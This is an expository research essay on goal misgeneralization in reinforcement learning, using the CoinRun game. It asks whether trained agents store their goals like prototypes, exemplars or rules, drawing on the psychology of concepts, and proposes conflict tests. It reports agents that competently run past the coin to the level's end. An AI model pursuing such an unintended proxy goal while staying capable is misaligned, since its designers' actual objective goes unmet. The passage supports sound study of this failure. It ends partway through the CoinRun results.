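# Goal misgeneralization as prototype-style generalization: do trained agents pursue the typical features of their targets?

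## Goal misgeneralization and theories of concepts

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its reward should have taught. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still cleared the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, even though only the coin had ever earned it any reward. This behaviour alone doesn't show which goal the agent had learned instead. It could have been to go right, to reach the wall, or to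 reach something less clearly defined, such as a typical end-of-level scene in which the coin was one small item among several.

Psychologists have studied for half a century what people store when they learn a category such as chair or bird. One answer is a prototype, a weighted summary of the features that instances usually have. If a network stored its goal in the same way, the agent would head for whatever best matched the usual appearance and location of its target, and a lone coin in the middle of a level might match poorly. This hypothesis takes its terms from research on human categories, which also supplies competing hypotheses.

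### How reinforcement learning trains an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation (in CoinRun, the pixels of the screen) and takes an action. Occasionally it also receives a reward, a number that the designers have tied to certain events. The reward in CoinRun is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The agent chooses actions using its policy, a function that gives each available action a probability in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for somewhat less than earlier ones. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training makes many small changes to its numerical weights. Reward only favours some changes over others, so whatever goal the finished agent has is a by-product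 of those changes rather than something its designers wrote into the network.

Many agents, including the CoinRun one, have a network with two outputs. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation, and the actor learns to choose actions that lead to situations with high estimates. The actor and the critic could therefore each encode something like a goal, and those goals could differ.

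Chance also affects how a trained agent behaves. A number called the random seed determines a training run's initial weights and its other chance elements. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how two settings of a network's weights can both score well in training and still behave differently in a later test. Which one a run reaches depends partly on the random initial weights and partly on the network's inductive biases, its tendency to pick up some patterns more readily than others. A result from a single seed may therefore be an accident of that seed. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents' behaviour held up across several seeds.

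The situations an agent encounters in training make up its training distribution. A program generates CoinRun's levels, so the agent sees many different layouts, and new levels from the same program test only ordinary generalization. An out-of-distribution test changes something that was regular in training, such as the position of the coin. The most useful kind for questions about goals is a conflict test, which separates cues (features of the situation that could guide the agent) that always occurred together in training, so that the agent has to choose between them.

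### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which the reward expresses, from the behavioural objective, which the agent appears to pursue. They define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably while appearing to optimize some other reward. The word "appearing" makes this definition awkward, because with enough ingenuity one can find a goal to fit almost any behaviour.

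Their formal version deals with this by comparing two explanations of the path an agent takes. The first is that the agent is pursuing a goal. The path's probability is then averaged over the candidate goals, with more weight on goals that seemed plausible beforehand. The second is that the agent is a mere device running some fixed policy, and the path's probability is averaged over possible devices in the same way. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and its paths are, on average, more probable under the goal-seeking explanation. They tested this in a small grid world where they could compute both averages. A policy that reliably walked to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started from a different square.

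The calculation is rarely feasible outside toy environments. Langosco and colleagues concede that a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose and that the calculations quickly become intractable, so in practice researchers propose a plausible behavioural objective and check whether the agent's behaviour fits it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, add that the definition of goal misgeneralization does not specify what counts as low reward. These gaps matter little when an agent runs straight past a coin, but they matter more when it collects some of what it should and some of what it should not.

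An agent that stops functioning in a new environment has lost its capabilities, which is different from goal misgeneralization. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view of a three-dimensional world upside down, it got stuck in one spot and did nothing coherent, so it would be odd to say it had a new goal. To exclude such cases, their definition also requires that the agent still have the capabilities needed for the intended objective in the new setting. As a provisional test of capability, they ask whether a little more training or prompting would quickly get the agent to perform the task well, compared with learning it from scratch.

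Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent scores highly while doing something they did not want. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it. Rewriting the CoinRun reward would not have helped, because the agent was already rewarded only for getting the coin.

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be diverse enough to produce robust skills, since otherwise the algorithm tends to memorize sequences of actions that fail as soon as something changes. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but stops correlating with it later. Both conditions are easy to meet, but together they do not guarantee goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a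 proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended objective, because it uses simpler features, uses features the network is biased toward, or provides more frequent feedback. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, calculate how rare the levels that separate a proxy from the true goal must be for training to accept a policy that pursues the proxy. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy could be optimal for the proxy and yet fall short of the best possible return for the true goal by more than a set amount. Let α be the share of such levels in training. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, with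 returns scaled from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that pursues the proxy on every level will meet this standard, because it loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss cannot exceed α. In the original CoinRun training, where the coin was always at the end of the level, α was effectively zero.

The theorem shows that training could end with the wrong goal, but it does not model inductive bias, so it leaves open which goal a given network will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a problem of predicting what an agent will do in new environments from how it was trained. A label like "go right" does not help much with that prediction, because researchers attach it after watching the agent. The definitions do not help either. Shah and colleagues say that theirs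 does not require the network to contain any representation of a goal. To predict what an agent will do when its familiar cues conflict, one needs some idea of what form the target takes in the trained network, and the psychology of concepts can help with that.

### Definitions and family resemblances

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts "the building blocks of thoughts". People use them to sort things, draw inferences, remember and decide. The oldest account holds that a concept is a definition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes as a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. For example, anyone who is both a man and unmarried is a bachelor, and no one else is. The rule account is similar but doesn't require a perfect definition. It still holds that people apply a concept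 by checking one or a few decisive features and ignoring the rest.

Hardly anyone has managed to define a concept. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) counts this as the main failing of the classical view and credits Ludwig Wittgenstein with the alternative. Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Any two of board games, card games and ball games share many features, but a child throwing a ball against a wall neither wins nor loses, and the card game patience involves no competition. He compared this to the resemblances among members of a family, some of whom may share a nose and others a gait, without all of them sharing any one trait.

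People's category judgments are also inconsistent, which we would not expect if they were applying definitions. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty college students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, then repeated the task in a second session. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about bookends. Students often contradicted their own earlier answers on such borderline items.

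### The experiments of Rosch and Mervis

Wittgenstein's suggestion remained a philosophical observation until Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, set out to measure it. Rosch had already found that people reliably rate some members of a category as better, or more typical, examples than others. For most people, a chair is very typical furniture and a telephone is not. To explain typicality, she and Mervis proposed that an item is typical to the extent that it shares features with other members of its category and not with members of neighbouring categories.

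They took six everyday categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), with twenty items in each, and asked 400 students to list the attributes of individual items, spending a minute and a half on each. The students never saw the items grouped by category. Each attribute's score was the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20, and each item's score was the sum of its attributes' scores, so items with widely shared attributes scored high. The ranking by this sum closely matched the ranking by typicality, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94.

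Hardly any attribute applied to all twenty members of a category. Four categories had exactly one such attribute and two had none, and some of these attributes did little to distinguish the category ("you eat it" is true of all fruit, but also of many other things). But the most typical members shared many attributes. The five most typical vehicles had 36 in common, while the five least typical had 2. Rosch and Mervis thought this explained why people feel so sure that a definition must exist. When asked about vehicles, people think of cars and trucks, which do have many features in common.

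The results supported the other half of the proposal, about neighbouring categories, equally well. More typical pictures of chairs shared fewer attributes with neighbours such as stools and sofas, and more typical pictures of cars shared fewer with neighbours such as trucks and motorcycles. The correlations between typicality and shared attributes were −0.67 for chairs and −0.86 for cars.

These findings are correlational, and experimenters can't control the history of natural categories. Rosch and Mervis therefore also built artificial categories from strings of letters and digits, with no symbol common to every member. In one design, some strings shared many symbols with the rest of their category and others shared few. Students learning to sort the strings made an average of 2.4 errors on those that shared the most symbols and 9.5 on those that shared the fewest. After practice, they still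 recognized the strings with more shared symbols faster, in 532 milliseconds versus 765, and judged them more typical. These differences did not appear when all the strings in a category shared symbols to the same degree. In a final experiment, students learned strings of this uniform kind alongside a second category that used some of the same symbols. They found the strings that had little overlap with the second category easier and judged them more typical.

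Cue validity underlies both halves of the result. The validity of a cue for a category is the number of times the cue occurs with that category divided by the total number of times it occurs. If someone sees wings a hundred times and eighty of those are on birds, wings have a validity of 0.8 for "bird". Rosch and Mervis argued that typical members are those whose features have the highest total validity, and that matching a new item to a prototype therefore takes account of all those frequencies at once with little effort.

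Cue validity doesn't explain why an agent trained on CoinRun would follow the coin rather than the end of the level, or the reverse. In training, reward always came with both, so both cues have about the highest validity possible. Rosch and Mervis noted that prototypes are shaped by the salience of particular attributes as well as by how frequently features are shared. Salience here means how readily a given learner picks up a feature, regardless of the feature's predictive value. It could matter a good deal in CoinRun, where a small coin sits beside a large wall.

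They also cautioned that family resemblance describes how a category is built, not what goes on in the head of someone using it. Several different mental processes could produce the same pattern of typicality.

### Concepts as stored examples

One such process uses no summary of the category. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people judge a new item by its similarity to particular instances they remember. The item calls up stored examples that resemble it and tends to receive their category. This exemplar account easily explains typicality. A robin resembles more remembered birds than a penguin does, so people judge it a better example of a bird without ever having computed an average. The account also explains a finding that had seemed to prove the existence of prototypes. People who have studied a set of patterns classify the central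 pattern, which they have never seen, about as quickly and accurately as the patterns they studied. On the exemplar account, this happens because the central pattern has the most close neighbours in memory.

The two accounts differ in how they combine features. A prototype model adds up the evidence from each matching feature, and each contributes independently of the others. In Medin and Schaffer's model, similarity on each feature is a number between 0 and 1, and overall similarity is the product of these numbers, so one bad mismatch can ruin an otherwise excellent match. Their example is a shop mannequin, which resembles a human being in many ways, but which nobody takes for one because it is not alive. An additive model should still count those resemblances as evidence that the mannequin is human.

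Testing the prototype account against the exemplar account required an item that was close to its category's prototype but resembled more cards from the other category than from its own. Thirty-two volunteers learned to sort nine cards into categories A and B. The cards showed geometric figures that varied in colour, form, size and number, with two values each, so each card can be written as four digits. The prototype of category A was 1111. Card 1110 matches it on three features and card 1010 on two, and the two cards differ only in form. Any prototype model must therefore predict that 1110 is at least as easy to learn as 1010, however the features are weighted. But 1010 was one feature away from two other A cards and no B cards, whereas 1110 was one feature away from one other A card and two B cards. The volunteers made an average of 4.9 errors with 1110 and 3.3 with 1010, as the exemplar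 account predicts.

The result is neat but narrow. The same difference appeared on the test after training but was not statistically significant, and only 19 of the 32 volunteers ever got through all nine cards without a mistake. Nine cards are also few enough to learn one by one, unlike the birds a person sees in a lifetime or the levels of a procedurally generated game.

The psychologist Robert Nosofsky expressed the idea geometrically. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, similarity falls exponentially with the distance between two items in a space of features. If distance is the sum of the differences on each feature, the exponential turns that sum into a product, which gives Medin and Schaffer's multiplicative rule, as Nosofsky had observed in 1984. A very close example therefore counts far more than one at a moderate distance.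 Psychologists continued to disagree, and later studies found that people relied on rules, summaries or remembered examples depending on the category and how much practice they had.

### From concepts to goals

A few writers have connected concepts with the goals of agents. *States as goal-directed concepts* (2023) suggests that an agent's internal summaries of its situation are concepts, which it forms to serve its goals. For example, things count as "fire" because they are good for getting warm. On this view, the goal shapes the concept. CoinRun raises the reverse possibility, that the agent's goal is made out of a concept and inherits its structure. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) recommends distinguishing the syntactic and semantic properties of goal representations, roughly their form and their meaning. Most discussion of goal misgeneralization has been about meaning, such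 as whether the agent is after the coin or the end of the level, while the theories of concepts are mainly about form.

Theories of categories apply imperfectly to goals. Someone sorting cards must assign each one to A or B, while an agent in a maze has to weigh destinations against each other and may have no perfect option. If anything, this makes graded accounts more attractive for goals than for categories, since both typicality and how strongly an agent favors a destination come in degrees. Exemplar accounts also face a difficulty, because a network like the CoinRun agent's keeps no list of past levels to consult. An exemplar account of its goal can only mean that its responses follow similarity to particular training scenes, as if it had stored them.

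With that allowance, all three accounts can apply to trained agents. The CoinRun agent might check for a single decisive feature, such as the end wall, and ignore everything else in view. It might respond to a weighted sum of the coin, the wall and the position, so that each attracts it somewhat and all three together attract it most. Or it might respond strongly only to scenes that closely match ones it has seen before, and hardly at all to a scene with one feature badly out of place. If a network has something like a concept of its target, which of these kinds is it?

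## What a prototype account of goals predicts

Inferring from an agent's behaviour which kind of concept it has requires a prediction from each account of how strongly a given place or object will attract the agent. One possible measure of this attraction is the longest detour the agent will make to reach the place or object. The formulas below are adapted from psychologists' models of categorization, which compute how well an item fits a category. Here they compute how strongly a place attracts an agent.

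### Three formulas for attraction

Suppose the target in training had n features. On the prototype account, the attraction of a place is a weighted sum:

attraction = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Here mᵢ is 1 if the place has feature i and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight wᵢ is how much that feature counts. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, describe a simple process by which a person could compute such a sum. It compares an item's features with the category's, adds to a running total for each match, subtracts for each mismatch, and accepts the item once the total is high enough. If "bird" has six features worth one point each, a robin, with all six, scores 6. A chicken lays eggs but lacks the other five features, so it scores −4. Subtracting for mismatches lowers the scores, but the amount each feature contributes still doesn't depend on the other features.

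The exemplar account compares the place with each remembered scene in turn:

attraction = the sum, over all remembered scenes, of s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the place and the remembered scene agree on feature i, and a fixed number between 0 and 1 if they differ. Medin and Schaffer divide this sum by the item's total similarity to the stored examples of every category to get a probability. A goal has no obvious rival category, so the simple version leaves out the division.

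On the rule account, attraction is 1 if the decisive feature is present and 0 if it is absent, whatever else is there.

Of the first two formulas, the sum gives a salient feature a large weight, while the product gives it a low similarity value. A mismatch on that feature then reduces the product more. Medin and Schaffer represent attention through these similarity values, so someone who attends to colour treats red and green as less alike than someone who doesn't.

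### The coin and the end wall

Suppose a target has two features, a coin and an end wall, which always occurred together in training. Both weights in the sum are 1, and a mismatch on either feature multiplies similarity by 0.3. One remembered scene is enough because every training target had both features. The table gives the attraction of each combination.

| What the agent finds | Weighted sum | Product | Coin rule | Wall rule |
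|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end wall | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin alone | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| End wall alone | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

A conflict test compares only the two middle rows. With these numbers, the sum and the product both give a tie, which small changes to either formula will break. The sum favours the wall if the wall's weight is 1.5 and the coin's is 0.5. The product favours the wall if a missing wall multiplies similarity by 0.1 and a missing coin multiplies it by 0.5. A wall rule also favours the wall. All three accounts therefore allow an agent to run past the coin to the wall, and repeating the test on a thousand levels would not help to choose between them.

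Testing all four combinations is more informative because it shows whether the effect of one cue depends on the other. The interaction in the last row is the attraction of both cues together, minus that of each cue alone, plus that of neither. In the sum, a coin adds 1 whether or not there is a wall behind it, so the interaction is 0, as it is for any weights. In the product, a coin adds 0.7 at the wall (1 minus 0.3) but only 0.21 away from it (0.3 minus 0.09), so the interaction is 0.49. For any two similarity values, the product's interaction is (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂), which is positive unless a mismatch on one of the cues does not reduce similarity.

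Single-feature rules also have an interaction of 0, but they are recognizable from the single-cue rows, where one cue has the full effect and the other has none. A rule that requires both cues gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, for an interaction of 1, and a rule that accepts either cue gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, for an interaction of −1.

The formulas also overlap at their extremes. A sum that puts all its weight on the wall is a wall rule, and so is a product in which a missing wall reduces similarity to 0 and a missing coin leaves it unchanged. Someone who chose the weights after seeing the results could call almost any agent a prototype agent, so a fair test needs an independent way to set them.

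### When the four-combination test misleads

The arithmetic works only if the researcher can measure attraction itself, but many measurements distort it. In *Concepts as Prototypes*, the psychologist James Hampton describes categorization as judging whether something matches a prototype closely enough to exceed a criterion. He notes that this sometimes gives the same results as a rule requiring all of the features or any one of them. Suppose an agent adds up its cues but sets out only when the sum reaches 1.5. A researcher who records only whether it sets out will see 1, 0, 0 and 0, which looks like a strong interaction. With a criterion of 0.5, the same agent produces 1, 1, 1 and 0. A yes-or-no measure can therefore make an additive agent look as if it follows either rule.

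Graded measures have a subtler problem, which is that the size of an interaction depends on the scale. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the product's interaction of 0.49 becomes 0 on a logarithmic scale. This matters in practice because many policies compute a score for each action and then convert the scores to probabilities with an exponential function. If a coin adds 1 to an action's score, it multiplies the odds of that action against any other by about 2.7, so effects that add in the agent's scores multiply in its odds.

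Medin and Schaffer's division can also remove the interaction, making an exemplar agent that stores both rewarded and unrewarded scenes look additive. Suppose the agent stores one rewarded scene with both cues and one unrewarded scene with neither, and its attraction to a place is the rewarded scene's share of the total similarity. Its attraction is then about 0.92 to a place with both cues, 0.5 to a place with either cue alone, and 0.08 to a place with neither, so the interaction is 0.

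Researchers can't completely avoid this problem with only two cues. Every graded account that gives both cues some weight ranks cases with both cues first and cases with neither last, and a researcher can always stretch or compress the scale between those extremes until the interaction disappears. An interaction is therefore evidence only if the researcher has a reason, fixed in advance, to trust the scale.

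Tests that depend only on which of two places attracts the agent more avoid the problem, but they require varied training targets. Suppose an agent has learned from two target scenes. One new place differs from the first scene in one feature and from the second in three, while another differs from each scene in two. If all features are equally salient, an additive account treats the two places alike, since each has four mismatches in total. The product rule, with similarity multiplied by 0.3 for each mismatch, gives the first place a score of 0.3 + 0.027 = 0.327 and the second 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and no rescaling can make these scores equal.

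Medin and Schaffer work through a similar case with four-digit items. Category A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001, category B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100, and the new item is 0101. Its two 1s count for A and its two 0s for B, so an equally weighted sum gives each category a 50% chance. But the item is one digit away from 0001 and two digits away from every member of B. With the similarity again at 0.3, their model assigns it to A 61% of the time.

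Varied targets are also needed to find out whether an agent has stored a summary or a set of memories. If every target had a coin and a wall, a thousand remembered scenes would produce the same pattern of attraction as one, only a thousand times as strong. A single stored summary would too, if the agent multiplied the feature matches. *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* compares two psychological models that multiply matches, one using individual examples and the other using clusters or prototypes, and proves that the first is a special case of the second. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, likewise point out that the theories technically differ only in how many reference points represent a category. The four-combination test can therefore show whether an agent adds or multiplies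 matches, if the scale is sound, but not what the agent has stored.

### Why the coin might count for less than the wall

Like cue validity, typicality can't explain why the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, because the coin and the end of the level were both present at every target. If typicality alone set the weights, both features would have equal weight, and a displaced coin would attract the agent as strongly as a wall with no coin. To predict that the agent will neglect the coin, we must also assume that the network learns the wall, or the position, more readily.

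There is good evidence that networks have biases of this kind. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They built artificial datasets in which two features predicted a label, varied the strength of each feature in the input, and compared trained networks with a statistically optimal classifier. When each feature alone was right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the stronger one. When the difference in strength was large enough, they relied more on the stronger feature even if it was less reliable.

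In one experiment by Hermann and colleagues, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape helped predict the label. ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, relied more on the circle as it grew larger, although both shapes were equally informative. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network relied more on the circle even if it was less informative. If this carries over to game-playing agents, they should give more weight to an end wall that fills much of the screen than to a coin. The experiment used classifiers, though, whereas an agent's movements affect which cues it sees and for how long.

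Hermann and colleagues also found that the bias grew with the number of layers and was small in linear models, which add up their weighted inputs. But perfect correlation can produce unequal weights even in a linear model. Suppose such a model predicts reward from two cues that always occur together, the coin with strength 1 in the input and the wall with strength 3. The model is trained by gradient descent, the usual method, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. If both weights start at zero, each changes in proportion to the strength of its input, so the wall's weight ends up three times the coin's. The wall's input is also three times as strong, so the wall contributes 90% of the prediction and the coin 10%. Further training doesn't correct this split, because any split with the right total fits the data equally well. The two features in Hermann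 and colleagues' datasets sometimes disagreed, which is probably why their linear models were nearly unbiased.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analyse what happens when a misleading feature holds for most but not all training examples. They break a network's output into components that it learns at different speeds. In a linear network, the components that correspond to large groups of similar examples are learned faster and keep more influence after training, provided that the examples within each group vary. This result would matter in a version of CoinRun where the coin sat by the end wall in 95% of levels and elsewhere in the rest. It doesn't predict whether an agent will pursue the coin or the wall when the two always appear together, because neither is then more common than the other.

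Adding salience makes the account more realistic but also easier to adjust after the fact. Hampton lists circularity among the standard complaints against prototype theory, because critics say it doesn't explain why people attend to certain features. Concluding that walls are salient because an agent ran to the wall would be circular in the same way. One remedy is to train separate agents on levels that contain only one of the cues, measure how quickly they learn, and use those speeds to set the salience weights before running the conflict test.

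With weights of 1.5 for the wall and 0.5 for the coin, the account predicts an attraction of 2 to both cues together, 1.5 to the wall alone, 0.5 to the coin alone and 0 when neither is present. The agent should therefore run past a displaced coin when there is a wall to reach. When there is nothing better around, it should still make a small detour for a coin, which an agent with a wall rule would ignore.

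### What would count against the account

Several findings would count against the claim that an agent has stored its goal as a weighted sum of typical features:

- A cue that accompanied every target has no pull of its own, alone or alongside other cues, although the network clearly detects it and learns it easily when trained on it alone.
- No number of weaker cues can outweigh the strongest one. A sum predicts such trade-offs, and people make them. Hampton found that the more childlike an already childlike face became, the less happy it had to look for people to count it as a "happy child".
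- The weights don't follow the training frequencies. If a torch burned beside 80% of targets and a flag flew over 40%, and the two were equally easy to see, the torch should attract the agent more.
- A feature that was common all over the level attracts the agent as much as an equally salient one found only at the target. Rosch and Mervis found that typical members of a category share few features with its neighbours, so a wall should count for less if similar walls stand everywhere.
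- Of two places that match the average target equally well, the agent strongly prefers the one that closely resembles a particular training scene.
- Agents that differ only in their random seed settle on different cues. Frequency and salience are the same for all of them, so the account would need a further explanation for the difference.

None of these results would rule out every version of the account. For example, a version that multiplies features together could accommodate a strong interaction between them, and an agent might store several prototypes. But each change makes the account's predictions less specific, and an account with enough prototypes is hard to distinguish from one in which the agent stores individual examples.

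The account also has trouble with variability. Zubek and Kuncheva give a standard example in which people judge an object halfway in size between a basketball and a watermelon. The object is more likely to be a watermelon, because watermelons vary in size and basketballs hardly do. A prototype that records only an average cannot represent this difference, but a set of remembered examples can. One could test this by training an agent on two kinds of target, one fixed in size and one variable, and then giving it a target of intermediate size.

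### Graded behaviour without a stored prototype

Passing all of these tests would not prove that an agent had stored a prototype. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) raised this problem for human concepts by applying the prototype researchers' methods to categories with exact definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure), alongside four ordinary categories (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable).

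In their first experiment, people rated how good an example of its category each item was. The ratings were graded for the defined categories as well as the ordinary ones. For instance, people rated 8 a better even number than 34. In the second experiment, people confirmed an item's membership faster when it was a better example, again for both kinds of category. In the third, the researchers asked new participants whether membership was a matter of degree. Participants said it was not for categories such as odd number, but then gave graded ratings anyway. Armstrong and colleagues argued that if these methods produce the same results for fruit and for even numbers, they can't reveal how either concept is structured.

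The objection applies at least as strongly to agents. An agent with a strict coin rule will behave in a graded way if it sometimes fails to notice coins that are far away or partly hidden. Averaging across agents can also mislead. Suppose half the agents in an experiment have a coin rule and half have a wall rule. Their average attraction is 1 when both cues are present, 0.5 when only one is and 0 when neither is. A weighted sum predicts the same results, although no agent combines the cues. Results averaged over seeds therefore can't show that any one agent weighs its cues. To show that, researchers have to test all four combinations on each agent and check that it isn't switching between two rules from one attempt to the next.

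Laurence and Margolis think Armstrong and colleagues conclude too much in their objection to prototypes. Someone can believe that evenness is all-or-nothing and still store a prototype of even numbers, made up of the usual signs that a number is even. On this view, the ratings reflect a prototype, but the prototype doesn't determine which numbers are even. Some psychologists go further and propose that a concept has two parts, a quick identification procedure that uses typical features and a core that people consult when they have time to think. Laurence and Margolis object that such a core brings back the old problem of finding definitions.

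In CoinRun, the agent is rewarded for reaching the coin, and the wall is at most a sign of where the coin is. A trained agent may have learned only such signs, with no core concept of the target to correct it when they mislead. A person who mistakes a vine for a snake can look again and find out, but training on the original levels never required the agent to make a second check.

Larochelle, Richard and Soulières (2000), in *What some effects might not be*, challenged the objection with new data. They found that typicality affected response times only in the larger defined categories, and that the strength of the association between an item and its category explained those effects better. When they controlled for that association and for familiarity, typicality had no reliable effect in the defined categories. In natural categories the pattern was the opposite. Similar gradations can therefore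 have different causes, which the right controls can separate.

*The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) argues almost the opposite, that even formal concepts are graded in people's minds. Some educated adults classified 798 as an odd number or refused to call a scalene triangle a triangle, even without time pressure and even when they could state the definition perfectly. A sizeable minority thought 400 was more even than 798. If that is right, the graded ratings for even numbers don't count against prototype theory, because the concept people use is graded too. The two replies can't both be fully right about defined categories, but either one weakens the argument that graded responses to "fruit" are uninformative because people also give graded responses to "even number".

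Neither reply shows that graded responses come from a stored summary. Hampton reports that Eleanor Rosch, who had urged caution with Mervis in 1975, went further in 1978 and doubted that prototypes were the actual representations. He adds that typicality ratings are a poor basis for choosing between theories, because people asked for a good example may consider how common it is or how well it serves a purpose. John is a more typical name for a British man than Tyrone, but presumably not because it is more similar to other names. An agent may likewise prefer a place for reasons unrelated to its resemblance to the target, such as a shorter or safer route.

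More recent work on generalization has reached a similar position. In *How do we generalize?*, Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021) asked whether people generalize from summaries of their experience or from separate memories combined when needed. They agreed that both probably happen, and warned against treating successful generalization as evidence of any particular mechanism. A single learner may also mix methods. *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* (2023) proposes that even people who know a perfect rule may be swayed by an item's likeness to earlier examples, as when a bat looks like a bird.

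Taylor and colleagues describe one kind of test that goes beyond gradation. In a 2012 experiment by Casale and colleagues, people learned to sort lines by length and slope, then saw lines well outside the range they had practised on. They applied what they had learned to these new lines when the task favoured a rule they could put into words, but not when it favoured gradual learning by association. For an agent, the equivalent would be to put the coin in surroundings unlike anything in training. A coin rule should still apply there, while attraction based on overall similarity should fade. Researchers have developed a separate measure for telling rules from similarity in neural networks.

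Researchers can also test the account more directly in networks, because they can change a network's internal activity, which is rarely possible with a person. If an agent has stored its goal as a weighted sum, some internal quantity should rise by a fixed amount for each typical cue and determine where the agent goes. Suppressing the coin's contribution should then lower that quantity by the same amount whether or not the agent is also facing a wall.

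## The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed CoinRun to test ordinary generalization to new levels. Touching an obstacle, whether moving or stationary, kills the character. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

Because the coin ends the level, an agent in training never sees the end of a level without a coin, never has to decide what to do after reaching the end, and never sees a coin behind the character. The character is always in the centre of the picture and approaches the coin from the left, so coins never appear in the left half, as Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) note in *Understanding RL Vision*. Moving the coin breaks all these regularities at once, so some of what an agent does in the test may simply be a response to unfamiliar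 scenes.

### Moving the coin

The agent that ran past the coin had trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for training an actor and a critic together. Its network received one frame at a time and had no memory of earlier ones. Koch, Langosco and colleagues first reported the result in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a year before the version of the paper that called it goal misgeneralization.

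The agent was tested on newly generated levels, with the coin in a random place it could reach. Runs in which the agent died or got stuck were counted separately from runs in which it missed the coin and went on to the end of the level. The second kind of failure suggests a wrong goal.

Koch and colleagues then trained more agents on levels where the coin was sometimes placed at random, and gave them all the same test. With random placement just 2% of the time, agents ran past the coin to the end far less often, and this failure became rarer as the percentage rose.

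This result fits poorly with the idea that a goal's weights record how often each feature occurred at the target. With 2% random placement, the wall was still beside the coin in about 98% of levels, so the wall's weight should hardly have changed. Learning from errors explains the result better. On the unusual levels, running past the coin earned nothing, and over 200 million steps even a small share of such levels gives training many chances to correct the network. The goal could still be a weighted sum of cues, but the weights would depend much more on which cue predicted reward when the cues disagreed than on how typical each cue was.

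Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory, and about 100 million training levels. They tested each trained agent on 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level again ran to the end and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. In the researchers' videos, such an agent still dodges monsters and obstacles, reaches the end, and stays there without reward until time runs out.

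The replication rules out two possible explanations for the failure, a lack of memory and a shortage of levels. Koch and colleagues' agent couldn't have remembered a coin that had scrolled off the screen, but an agent with a memory failed in the same way. Using a thousand times as many levels also made no difference.

Varying the coin's position did help. Shah and colleagues trained other agents with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and these agents then collected coins wherever they were. Coins were moved in steps of 10% of the level's length, so the agents had trained with only three horizontal positions. An agent sees only the part of the level around it, so a coin some way short of the end wall probably looks much like one in the middle, which would help explain why three positions were enough.

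### Whether the coin still attracts the agent

An agent that ignores the coin will still collect many coins, because a coin in the middle of a level often lies in its path. To measure how many, Stuart Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used a baseline program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels with moved coins. An agent trained in the standard way got it in 59.13% of 50,000 such levels.

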